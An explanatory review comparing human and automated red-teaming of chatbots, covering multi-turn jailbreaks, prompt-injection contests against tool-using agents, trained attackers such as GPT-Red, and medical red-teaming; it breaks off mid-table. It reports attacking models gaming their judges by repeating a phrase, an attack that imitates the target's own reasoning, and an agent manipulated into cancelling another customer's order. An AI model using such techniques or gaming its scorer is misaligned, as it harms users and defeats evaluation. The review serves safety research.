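# Human red-teaming of AI chatbots: strengths, labour costs and how well testers' strategies match real conversations

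## What human red-teaming is and how a session runs

Human red-teaming means paying or inviting people to talk to an AI system and try to make it misbehave, so that its developer learns of the faults before ordinary users run into them. The system under test, or target model, is usually a chatbot. Misbehaviour can mean anything the developer has ruled out, from insults to medical misinformation to help with a crime. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". When the same vague wording appeared in a US executive order, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that it left out which flaws count, who should look for them and what anyone has to do with the results.

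The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. The Prussian army's tabletop *Kriegsspiel* of 1812 gave the enemy red pieces, and the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government used red for the Soviet Union. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with independent evaluators who played the attacker against classified systems.

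Red-teaming a chatbot mostly involves typing messages to it, whereas a security red team breaks into a network. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the example of a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models, with challenges such as getting a model to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a (fake) credit card number. CSET cites experts who consider this closer to stress-testing software than to hacking. Some researchers want to return to the older, wider meaning of red-teaming. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, before anyone builds anything, whether the problem needs AI at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming should be treated as a specialised branch of security red-teaming, so that testers also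 examine the ordinary software around the model. The narrow sense, testing a chatbot by sending it messages, is more useful for studying what human testers add, because a person and a program can both message the same chatbot and a researcher can compare the results.

Red-teaming also differs from a benchmark, which is a fixed list of test prompts with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same list, so scores compare directly and anyone can rerun the test, but the prompts don't change in response to the chatbot's answers. A red-teamer tries another approach if the chatbot refuses and pushes further if it partly complies, so no two exercises are quite the same test. Developers can regain some repeatability by reusing the data afterwards. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company checks the data from a red-teaming campaign for quality and then turns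 it into automated evaluations for later models.

### Who does the attacking

The term "human red-teamer" covers people with very little in common. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) collects 38 works on manual red-teaming and 190 on automated methods, and reprints the instructions from five exercises with human participants. Those five exercises give a fair idea of the range of testers.

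Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform, and organisers don't require particular expertise. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to make the assistant "behave badly", offered a few sample topics and let them decide what counted as harmful. Meta gave its crowdworkers definitions of hate speech, personal attack and profanity, and limited their messages to 30 words.

Domain experts are useful largely because they can recognise harmful answers that others would miss. A layperson can get a chatbot to suggest a dangerous drug dose without noticing the danger. OpenAI first works out which risks a new model is likely to pose, then recruits experts in relevant areas, such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity, regional politics or particular languages. It expects that people will need to know more to judge models' answers as the models improve.

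The security professionals in the 2026 collection earned $2,000 for ten hours, but they attacked computer systems rather than a chatbot, so their results do not carry over directly. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, staff at outsourcing firms that test other companies' language models described the job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Another interviewee compared red teams to security guards who stop a model from giving out harmful information.

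Contest entrants sign up on their own initiative to win prize money. The contest among the five, which Feffer and colleagues list under the UK's AI Security Institute, drew at least a thousand people. Most of the exercises whose size they recorded had fewer than a hundred. The contest's instructions were written for people who already knew how to break AI agents.

Testers from affected groups have first-hand experience of the harm. A study at KAIST, a South Korean university, recruited people who had experienced stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the country's provincial universities, and paid them $38 to get chatbots to produce such stereotypes. Anyone who got stuck could consult a card that suggested a strategy, or general approach, such as role play.

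These groups overlap, and they differ in more than skill. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdworkers had limited time and restricted access to the model, while experts had looser limits and sometimes used a version with its safeguards removed. Comparisons of experts with crowdworkers can therefore easily reflect differences in time and access rather than skill.

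### One session, from instruction to verdict

The best-documented example of a full session comes from Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 dialogues with one of Google's models, an average of about 37 each. Most participants both red-teamed and rated finished dialogues, but nobody saw the same dialogue twice. All of them lived in the United States. The organisers paid them by time spent, so nobody gained by rushing.

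A session begins with a sheet of instructions that a program has assembled from a template. It fills in up to five parameters:

- the rule, taken from the developer's content policy, that the red-teamer should get the chatbot to break;
- the level of adversariality (low, medium or high), which at the top setting permits begging, threats and trickery;
- a use case to act out, such as looking for information or entertainment;
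- a topic, which the red-teamer chooses freely but has to settle before starting;
- a demographic group to target, when the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes.

The program draws the values at random to improve coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible failures an exercise has tried. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people with open-ended instructions tend towards familiar or easy faults, and that hiring more of them is expensive and may only turn up more faults of the same kind. Random assignment makes them try combinations they would not have picked. The study used four race labels and three gender labels, singly or in pairs (with "non-binary" left out of the pairs), which makes 15 possible targets for each of the two rules on hate and stereotypes. Random assignment also lets the researchers examine later which parameters made failures more likely. They stopped at five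 parameters because red-teamers have to keep them all in mind while talking. They also concede that specialists may find such a sheet of instructions a hindrance.

The red-teamer then has a multi-turn conversation with the chatbot, sending several messages so that they can build on what the chatbot has already conceded. Weidinger and colleagues suggested 10 to 15 turns but let the red-teamer decide when to stop. The average was 16.4 turns, plus or minus 11.3, so some conversations must have been very short and others more than twice the suggested length. Afterwards the red-teamer records whether the chatbot broke the assigned rule or any other, and which demographic groups came up.

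Two annotators read the finished dialogue and each rate whether the chatbot broke the rule, so the verdict doesn't rest on the red-teamer's opinion alone. They choose from four ratings (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not) and write down why. The form includes a reminder to judge the chatbot and ignore the user's behaviour, which is often worse in these dialogues. Annotators from a demographic group normally rated the attacks on that group, and medical professionals or fact-checkers rated dialogues in their own fields.

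If the two ratings are two or more steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, reads the dialogue and both explanations and adds a rating. The study keeps all three ratings. "Definitely broke" and "probably didn't" are two steps apart, so that disagreement goes to an arbitrator. But two annotators can disagree on the yes-or-no question without triggering a third opinion, because "probably broke" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart.

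Annotators often disagreed. Weidinger and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement came from people reading the instructions differently, but much of it was over hard questions, such as whether a short story with a stereotyped character promotes the stereotype. Another was whether the chatbot or the person who tricked it is at fault when it behaves well for ten messages and then gives way to a trick. Some annotators blamed the attacker. Every figure for how often people "succeed" in breaking a chatbot depends on judgments like these.

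### What an automated attacker does

An automated attacker is software, usually a language model, that writes and refines the probing messages. The introduction to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes the usual case for automation, which is that manual red-teaming needs skilled people, planning and a lot of time, and that testers are inconsistent and overlook some lines of attack.

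In automated red-teaming, a person gives an attacking model a goal and some instructions. The model writes a message, and a program passes it to the target model. Another model, the judge, does the annotator's job and scores the reply, often from 1 to 10. The attacking model receives the score, rewrites its message and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. PAIR, a widely used method, allows 20 queries. Other methods train the attacking model. OpenAI had one model brainstorm goals and trained another to achieve them, with one reward for success and a second for attacks that differed from earlier ones. It added the second reward because automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that failed.

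In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues identify the timing of scoring as one of the sharpest differences between human and automated red-teaming. Human exercises usually score an attack only after it ends. A STAR red-teamer had only the chatbot's replies as guidance, while an automated attacker gets a score after every attempt. That is an advantage, but it makes the attacker dependent on the judge that assigns the scores. If the judge consistently misses certain faults or gives high scores too easily, the attacking model will learn to exploit those errors, and the extra "successes" may not be faults that a person would recognise.

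### Counting successes

Most comparisons use the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of *attempts* that an annotator or judge marks as successful or the share of test *goals* (say, 100 forbidden requests) that the attacker achieved at least once. The simulations by Feffer and colleagues use the first meaning, counting the share of judged replies that scored 6 or more out of 10. The two figures can differ widely because the share of goals achieved grows with the number of tries.

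The arithmetic is short. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
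| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% |

In an invented example, a red-teamer gets one conversation per goal and succeeds 30% of the time, while a program makes 50 attempts per goal, each with a 5% chance of success. The person is six times as likely to succeed on a given attempt, but the program achieves 92% of the goals and the person only 30%. Both measures are correct, but either one alone would mislead a reader.

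The formula is only a guide because real attempts are not independent. An attacker that learns from its failures will succeed more often than the table shows. Success rates will be lower than shown if some goals are harder than others. For example, if attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the average is still 5% per attempt, but 50 attempts per goal will achieve only about half the goals instead of 92%. The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will report a false success on 39% of goals after 50 attempts. The results also depend on what counts as an attempt, since a 16-turn STAR dialogue can be counted as one attempt or as 16 queries.

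A developer deciding whether to pay for human testers needs to know more than the success rate, even if it was counted carefully. Fifty successes may be fifty different faults or the same fault found fifty times, so the developer needs separate evidence on whether people find faults that software misses. It also matters how many hours the work takes (STAR took 3,236, about half of them spent on rating) and how it affects the people who read the results. Two exercises may be impossible to compare if their instructions, judges or numbers of attempts differ. Red-teamers may also converge on the same few strategies, so that a team of 225 tries little that a team of 20 would not. And someone trying to break a chatbot may behave nothing like someone who wants help with a cover letter, in which case an exercise could do well in every other respect and still miss the failures that the second person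 meets.

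## Head-to-head comparisons of people and automated attackers

Researchers have seldom given people and automated attackers the same task, and the few direct comparisons disagree. In 2024, experienced red-teamers beat automated attackers by a wide margin. By mid-2026, a trained automated attacker was outscoring people on scenarios from a public contest. Part of that change came from better software, and much of the rest came from how many tries each side got and how the researchers counted them.

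### Many turns for people, one message for software

Scale AI, a company that red-teams models commercially, found the widest gap in favour of people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) took 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of whether models refuse what they should. They tried them on four versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B. Each version had a different defence against jailbreaks, messages that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

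Each human red-teamer had 30 minutes in a chat window per request and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful. After a partial success, another red-teamer started over without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every full success. If the reviewer rejected it, one more red-teamer tried the request and a different reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o, used as an automated judge, then rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved. One request could therefore take three people a total of 90 minutes of attack time. Nearly all the testers had already worked on at least three leading models before release.

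The automated attackers were six existing programs run at their default settings. Some rewrote their message after a failure, but every message opened a new conversation. Two could read the target model's internal weights, which the people could not. Li and colleagues also pooled the programs' results, counting a request as broken if any of the six broke it.

| Defence | People | Six programs pooled | Best single program |
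|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

These are shares of the 240 requests, not of attempts. People also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against the fourth defence, CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. But Scale AI did not run the six programs on CYGNET, and the developers may have tested it with different background instructions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

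Testers could make many failed attempts in a 30-minute session, with no penalty for the number of messages they sent. In a survey afterwards, they described returning to an earlier point in a conversation after a refusal and branching off from there. A successful attack took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The judging, however, was slightly stricter for people than for software. Every success needed approval from GPT-4o and a reviewer, but a human success also needed the red-teamer's approval.

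Of the successful conversations, 91.6% had more than one turn. If that share was the same for every defence, people broke only about 4% of the requests on RR with a single message, 6% on LAT and 7% on DERTA, fewer than the pooled automated attacks did. These figures are a lower bound on what people could do in one message, because testers who could send several had no reason to fit everything into the first. Li and colleagues suggest limiting red-teamers to one turn, which would show how much of the gap between people and programs came from the extra turns. They also had to leave out Crescendo, the automated attack closest to their own set-up, because its code was not yet public.

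Later work on automated attackers supports the idea that attacks succeed more often over several turns. *FERRET* (2026) presents an automated attacker that plans whole conversations and can add images. Human annotators judged 27.4% of 1,000 of its examples successful. Its success rate on single-turn examples was 6%, and FLIRT, an older single-turn program, reached 4.8%. The 27.4% can't be compared with Scale AI's figures because the targets were different and no human attackers took part.

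A later attack on RR, also known as Circuit Breakers, offers a stronger clue. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, updating it after each batch of scores. It ran 32 sessions of five tries for each HarmBench request and reached a 100% success rate, compared with 8.3% for the six programs of 2024 and 51.7% for people. Each try was a single text, so breaking RR did not require a conversation. Unlike the Scale AI testers, the program received the methods section of the paper on the defence, and scores that drew on the probability the target model assigned to the harmful answer. Even so, the result shows that a well-equipped program can beat RR too. The weakness of the 2024 programs probably explains as much of the gap between them and people as their lack of multi-turn conversation does.

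Despite these caveats, people exposed a much larger difference between RR and LAT than the six programs did. The programs succeeded on 8.3% of requests against RR and 10.0% against LAT, while people succeeded on half against RR and three quarters against LAT. A developer who had run only the programs could not have known which defence would hold up better against people. Harassment and bullying requests were also harder for the programs than for the red-teamers, although HarmBench has only 21 of them.

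The same team used 43 biosecurity questions to test "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The red-teamers had no technical background in the field and struggled to make progress in 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and let them choose their questions. The share of questions for which people recovered answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than for the six programs combined. This took them 240 hours, or about five and a half hours per question. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. They warn that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result, and they explicitly decline to call human red-teaming superior.

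### An open platform where scripts did better

Automated attacks did better than manual ones in the largest dataset. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 messages that 1,674 users sent to 30 challenges on the Crucible platform between February 2024 and March 2025. The researchers work at Dreadnode, the AI security firm that runs the platform. In a typical challenge, a chatbot guards a secret string and the user has to extract it. The platform can check the string automatically, so the study avoids the disagreements between annotators that affect exercises like STAR. Users can type into a web chat or send messages from a script, and Dreadnode supplies sample code for scripts.

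Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. These rates count each user-challenge pair once, however many messages the user sent. Counted by message, the overall success rate was only 1.97%. The claim that "5.2% of users" used automation also refers to user-challenge pairs, since 347 of roughly 6,600 pairs involved some automation.

An "automated" pair in this study is a person and a challenge on which that person used a script. Of the 347 automated pairs, 187 mixed scripted sessions with typed ones. The mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time and the purely scripted ones 76.9%. So the study compares people who wrote or adapted a program with people who didn't, and doesn't test whether a program can replace a red-teamer.

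The labels are also a problem, because Mulla and colleagues inferred whether users had run a script instead of asking them. They started with rules of thumb, labelling a session automated if it had more than 1,000 messages in total or more than 40 in a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models then sorted the less obvious sessions. The labels therefore partly reflect persistence. Someone who opened a challenge, sent four messages and left counts as a manual failure. Such users were common. The median user sent 18 messages in total, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. At the other end, one user sent 37,698 messages, nearly 18% of the dataset.

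The choice of challenges does not explain the gap between manual and automated success rates. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody bothers to write a script for a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so automation is more common on the harder ones. But applying the manual success rate on each challenge to the mix of challenges that automated users attempted gives about 48%, almost the same as the headline manual rate of 47.6%. (The calculation uses the paper's rounded percentages for each challenge.) Differences between the users could still distort the comparison. Someone able and motivated to write a script would probably have done better than average by hand as well, and the data can't separate the effect of the script from that of the person using it.

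Manual users had the higher success rate on five of the 30 challenges, but most of these comparisons have too little data to interpret. On squeeze3, only about two users tried automation, and both failed. On extractor, the most popular challenge, with 831 users, the success rate was 33% for manual users and 27% for those using automation, but the latter group had only about 17 people.

People who succeeded by hand were often faster. The paper reports a median of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Manual users were also faster on average in 18 of the 27 challenges that both groups solved. This is roughly what one would expect if people solve the easy challenges before they think of writing a script. Timing also starts with a user's first message, so if someone tries by hand for an hour before switching to a script, that hour counts towards the automated time.

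The detailed speed figures are unreliable. Mulla and colleagues' headline figure is that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but the two medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. For a challenge called popcorn, the text gives a manual solution time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows no manual solutions. The median times for different types of challenge also conflict with their conclusion that people have the advantage where a challenge calls for creative leaps and scripts where it calls for systematic search. People were 13 minutes faster on the systematic-search challenges, and scripts were 12 minutes faster on those where the chatbot connects to another system such as a database.

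The paper reports an average of 472.5 messages per automated session and 8.0 per manual one, but the automated figure has a similar problem. Across 868 automated sessions, it would imply about 410,000 messages, nearly twice as many as the dataset contains. If the manual average is right, the automated average should be closer to 70. Automated sessions would still contain about nine times as many attempts as manual ones, which could explain much of their advantage even if scripted messages were individually no better than typed ones.

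### Five hundred people and one run of a program

Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 of the defences they studied, most with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. They used several kinds of attacker, including people, and compared the people with one of the automated attackers in an appendix.

The task was prompt injection, rather than the jailbreaking in the Scale AI study. The target was an agent, a chatbot that can act through tools such as email or a calendar. An attacker plants text that the agent will read while working for someone else, to try to make it do something its user never asked for, such as messaging a stranger. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote their texts in a web form, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised.

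The automated attacker ran an evolutionary search. It kept a pool of candidate texts, had a language model rewrite the promising ones, tested the rewrites on the target and used a score from 1 to 10 to decide which texts to keep. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons to distrust comparisons between human and automated attackers. First, an open contest draws experts, beginners and people who spam submissions, perhaps with a script, so an average over all submissions understates what a good attacker can do. Second, a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person before its first success and still finish sooner, so which one looks more efficient depends on whether the comparison counts attempts or time.

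The contest's average success rates can be misleading. Success rates per submission were often below 3%, and a few round to 0.0%, even though competitors beat every challenge. In several cases, a model looked weaker with a defence than without one. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with a filter called PromptGuard and 9.3% of the time without it. The filter seems unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest gave higher scores for shorter texts, so people who had found a working attack had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it, and each one that worked raised the average.

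Nasr and colleagues' fairest comparison covers 29 scenarios that both people and the search program tried. People broke all of them, counting a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded, while the program broke 69%. People also needed fewer queries, and the best participant used as few as 50.

But hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario, while the program had one run at each. Nasr and colleagues note that its results varied a lot from run to run and that it would probably gain from restarts. Comparing one person with one run is fairer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them reached 75%, or about 22 scenarios, compared with the program's 20. The other two did worse than the program. This comparison is still rough because the people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others.

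The "100% against 69%" that Nasr and colleagues report in their main text compares a crowd of people with an automated attacker. It is a good reason for a developer to open a system to several hundred outsiders. For a developer who can afford only one or two red-teamers, the individual results matter more, and they show no clear advantage for a person over the automated attacker.

Nasr and colleagues compared their results with those from two older fields. Researchers found years ago that a short program fools image classifiers far better than any person can. In computer security, people assisted by software still find the best attacks, except where the problem is a plain search, such as guessing passwords. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues thought language models were closer to computer security, because people were still often the more successful attackers. They limited that judgment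 to the present, and it was challenged within nine months.

### A trained attacker passes people

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained specifically for red-teaming. GPT-Red learns through self-play, training against defending models that are learning at the same time, so it has to find new attacks as they improve. In each round it gets a goal and a place where it may plant text, such as one search result. It can test drafts on the defending model and revise them before submitting a final version. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works, and the defending model gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original job.

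Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, replaced the human contestants' attacks with ones written by models, and tested these on GPT-5.1. Without access to the target, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI general-purpose model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the contestants' average success rate with a single attack per scenario. With access, it did clearly better than the contestants, and GPT-Red did better still.

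The GPT-5.5 result may be the more informative of the two. In the Scale AI study, six purpose-built programs together did far worse than a group of experienced people. Two years later, a general-purpose model could match contest entrants without testing its attack first.

This result warrants caution because OpenAI built both the attacker and the target and ran the test itself. GPT-Red had also trained extensively against other OpenAI models, and few contestants had probably had comparable practice. The human figure is an average across people of mixed skill, so a program that beats it may still lose to the best entrants. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

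They also tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. None of the contestants' old attacks worked on it; one apparent success was a grading error. GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the human attacks were a fixed list from the previous year, while GPT-Red could adapt to the new model. A fair test would let people develop new attacks against GPT-5.6.

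Wallace and colleagues estimate that training GPT-Red, the winning attacker, took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for the equivalent training stage of its recent commercial models. When Scale AI said that human testers cost orders of magnitude more than software, it was referring to programs that anyone could download and run. That comparison doesn't obviously hold for an attacker like GPT-Red, at least until its owner has spread the training cost over a very large number of tests.

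Other researchers still pay human testers. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against prompt injection with two automated attackers and seven human experts, who worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000, or nearly $140 an hour. The researchers pooled all the attacks and replayed them against six models. Pooling is a sensible way to test a defence, because a defender has to worry about any attack that works. But the pooled success rates can't show how much the experts added to what the automated attackers found.

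The difficulty extends beyond these studies, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when a success rate measures an attack's strength. In the comparisons so far, the human side has been a team of three with 90 minutes, a casual visitor, a crowd of hundreds or a set of old contest entries.

### Which advantages people keep

Automated attackers are better than people at volume and systematic search. In one scripted session on Crucible, 613 messages failed before the 614th worked, and few people would type that many. However, Wallace and colleagues found that repetition alone was less effective than revision. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its message after each failure succeeded more often than one that made independent tries, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

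Adaptation is harder to claim as a human strength now than it was in 2024. The Scale AI testers described learning what each defence reacted to, dropping approaches that had worked on the previous one and finding others. GPT-Red now does something similar. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine different models, attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests that it had fitted them to particular weaknesses. They also had GPT-Red practise on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real machine to cut a price, order an expensive item to sell for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

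All of these comparisons use prompt injection, in which the attacker usually has one piece of text to plant and a program can check whether the attack worked. Red-teaming a chatbot mostly means long conversations about harmful content. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, and their comparison with people covers neither. The direct evidence that people do better in conversation comes from a 2024 comparison with programs that couldn't hold a conversation, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter model. It would be unwise to rely on that evidence for a current model, but these studies neither overturn it nor offer anything newer.

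People are also supposed to be good at combining ideas. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and software carry them out, but their results provide little evidence for this. Users who mixed typing with scripts did worse than those who used scripts alone. That may be only because people switch methods when they are stuck, so the result doesn't refute the advice either. Software can also combine approaches. For example, GPT-Red can write code that merges several strategies into one attack. A human advantage in combining ideas is plausible, but none of these studies measures it separately.

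The strongest remaining claim for human testers is that they discover new strategies first, but the evidence is mixed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the attacks from their evolutionary search that was completely new to the literature or the internet. During training, however, GPT-Red produced text that imitates the target model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as conclusions it had already reached. Wallace and colleagues describe this strategy as new when GPT-Red found it, and a separate group of researchers published the same idea at around the same time. One example doesn't show that software can find new strategies regularly, but it does rule out the claim that automated attackers only rearrange what people have already invented.

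"Discovery" can also mean noticing a kind of harm that nobody had thought to look for. None of the comparisons tests this, because in every one the goals came from a list (HarmBench requests, secret strings or unauthorised emails). A red-teamer who noticed a chatbot giving subtly bad advice about something off the list would have scored nothing. The studies therefore provide no evidence for or against the most commonly cited reason for hiring people, which is that they find problems the organisers didn't anticipate.

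People have a clearer advantage in recognising when a "success" is worthless. In one of the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase, which raised its score without showing anything useful about the defence. Wallace and colleagues give another example from attackers they trained. The target model had instructions never to use Unicode symbols, a rule meant for characters such as emojis. The attacker sent a request in Chinese for a reply in Chinese. Because Chinese characters are Unicode symbols, the checking program marked the reply as a violation. A person would have seen a chatbot replying in the language the user had requested.

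## Studies with domain experts and members of affected groups

In most of the contests between people and software, a program or an ordinary reader could recognise a success, such as a leaked password or a message to a stranger. Faults in medical or mental-health advice are harder to see. Specialist knowledge could help people recognise them and help red-teamers think of questions that the chatbot will answer badly. Personal experience, for example of racial abuse, might help in both ways. There is stronger evidence that knowledge and experience help people judge answers than that they help people attack chatbots, but few studies have compared experts or affected people with anyone else.

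### Doctors' questions about medicine

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event with 80 participants, including clinicians, students and technical professionals. Every table had at least one doctor and one computer scientist or engineer. Participants wrote questions that a doctor might ask ChatGPT, some based on invented patient notes. The organisers wanted difficult questions but ruled out provocations that nobody would use in a hospital, such as telling the chatbot it is a racist doctor.

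The event produced 376 prompts. The researchers ran them on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on GPT-4o, for a total of 1,504 answers. Overall, 20.1% of the answers were inappropriate, and the rate ranged from 16.5% for GPT-4 to 25.8% for GPT-3.5. About half of the inappropriate answers contained factual errors or made-up information, and a third showed bias. Because participants wrote the prompts to be hard, the 20.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT misled doctors in ordinary use.

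Some of the faults needed no medical training to spot. When a participant asked for the due date of a patient whose last period was on 1 September, GPT-3.5 gave 30 November. Most lay testers would miss others. One participant asked whether a woman with chest pain could be having a STEMI, a type of heart attack named after a rise in the ST segment of an electrocardiogram, if her own trace showed no such rise. GPT-4 answered no, which sounds true by definition. A reviewer pointed out that the rise can take up to 12 hours to appear, so an early trace without it doesn't rule out the attack.

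Finding other faults required patience more than medical knowledge. GPT-4 cited three papers to support its advice on counselling a patient in pain. All three exist, in the journals it named, but none supports the advice. A tester who checked only that the papers existed would have missed the problem. Chang and colleagues found that inappropriate answers in general tended to be subtle and slow to verify.

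Medical knowledge also seems to have helped participants ask revealing questions. The chatbot would usually warn that medicine no longer advises adjusting an estimate of kidney function for Black patients if participants asked about this directly, but it usually gave no warning when they asked it to calculate the estimate with the old formula, which a tester would have to know about. Participants with medical backgrounds also brought ethically difficult cases. In one, GPT-3.5 played the doctor of an 89-year-old man who had refused resuscitation. When a relative threatened to sue, GPT-3.5 agreed to suspend the do-not-resuscitate order for the night. A tester without medical training might well have seen this as kindness to a worried family.

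These examples are persuasive, but every table mixed doctors with technical people, and no table of laypeople worked on the same task. The final verdicts also came from six medical students. Two read each answer, with a third to break ties, and they had access to a medical library. The study therefore shows what readers with some training and time to look things up can catch, but not that the job needs a senior doctor.

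*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar workshop, held at a conference in August 2024. Of the 46 participants, 18 had a clinical background, and each of the 12 groups included at least one clinical expert. A clinician described their daily work to the group, which then tried requests that might help with it. The organisers told everyone to assume a well-meaning user. In about two hours, the groups found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers.

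One participant typed "Metamorphosia", a misspelling of metamorphopsia (distorted vision), and Llama 3 explained how caterpillars become butterflies. A tester who didn't know the medical term would be unlikely to make that mistake. Another prompt told GPT-4o to act as a joint-replacement surgeon and described a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain. GPT-4o favoured replacing the knee, but the workshop's reviewers thought she probably had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa, none of which is a good reason for the operation. One of the plainest failures could be judged without medical knowledge. A participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement in the spine.

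Participants recorded only failures, so the workshop has no failure rate to compare with the 20.1% from the earlier event. The organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later. Their results, added up across models, show that the original fault reappeared in 27 of 37 repeats on the same model and in 62 of 103 tries on a different one. GPT-4o did best, with only 4 of the 14 faults that participants had found in other models. An expert's prompt can therefore be worth reusing on other models, but each new answer still needs someone able to judge it. In the earlier study, 81 prompts got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from a newer version.

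### Cases written by clinicians, conversations run by software

In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians wrote 106 cases of teenagers seeking help or advice, and a language model played the teenagers in conversations with chatbots. Each case had an opening message, facts that the teenager might reveal later and a description of what a safe chatbot would do. At certain points, such as when the chatbot offered help or refused a request, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. The study tested 18 chatbots, each with and without extra instructions about teenage users, and produced 32,555 conversations.

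The clinicians chose which of the teenager's reactions to vary in each case. Without the extra instructions, a teenager who kept pressing after a refusal raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points on helping with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness. A teenager who turned down outside help raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 points. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass in many of these conversations.

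The extra instructions reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases. The overall rates are higher than they would be for single conversations, because Mock and colleagues counted a failure if it occurred in any of the roughly nine versions of a case. Without the extra instructions, the failure rate for individual versions was 19.9% where the teenager accepted help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it.

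The study included no cases written by laypeople, so it can't show how much of this depended on clinical knowledge. A parent or teacher might also have thought of a teenager who refuses help, but would probably have had more trouble specifying which hints of suicide risk a chatbot should follow up.

Clinical experience can also help explain a failure after software has found it. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) describes mental-health professionals reviewing the results of an automated test. Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, received high scores from patients but also had many adverse outcomes. One clinician recognised this combination from early in their career, when clients had liked them but done badly, and could explain why a pleasant conversation might be a warning sign.

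### Judging and attacking on behalf of one's own group

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether belonging to a targeted group affects people's attacks and ratings. STAR normally uses ratings from members of the targeted group, but the researchers also collected some from people outside it. They assigned half the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people.

| What the researchers measured | Group members | Others | Significant difference? |
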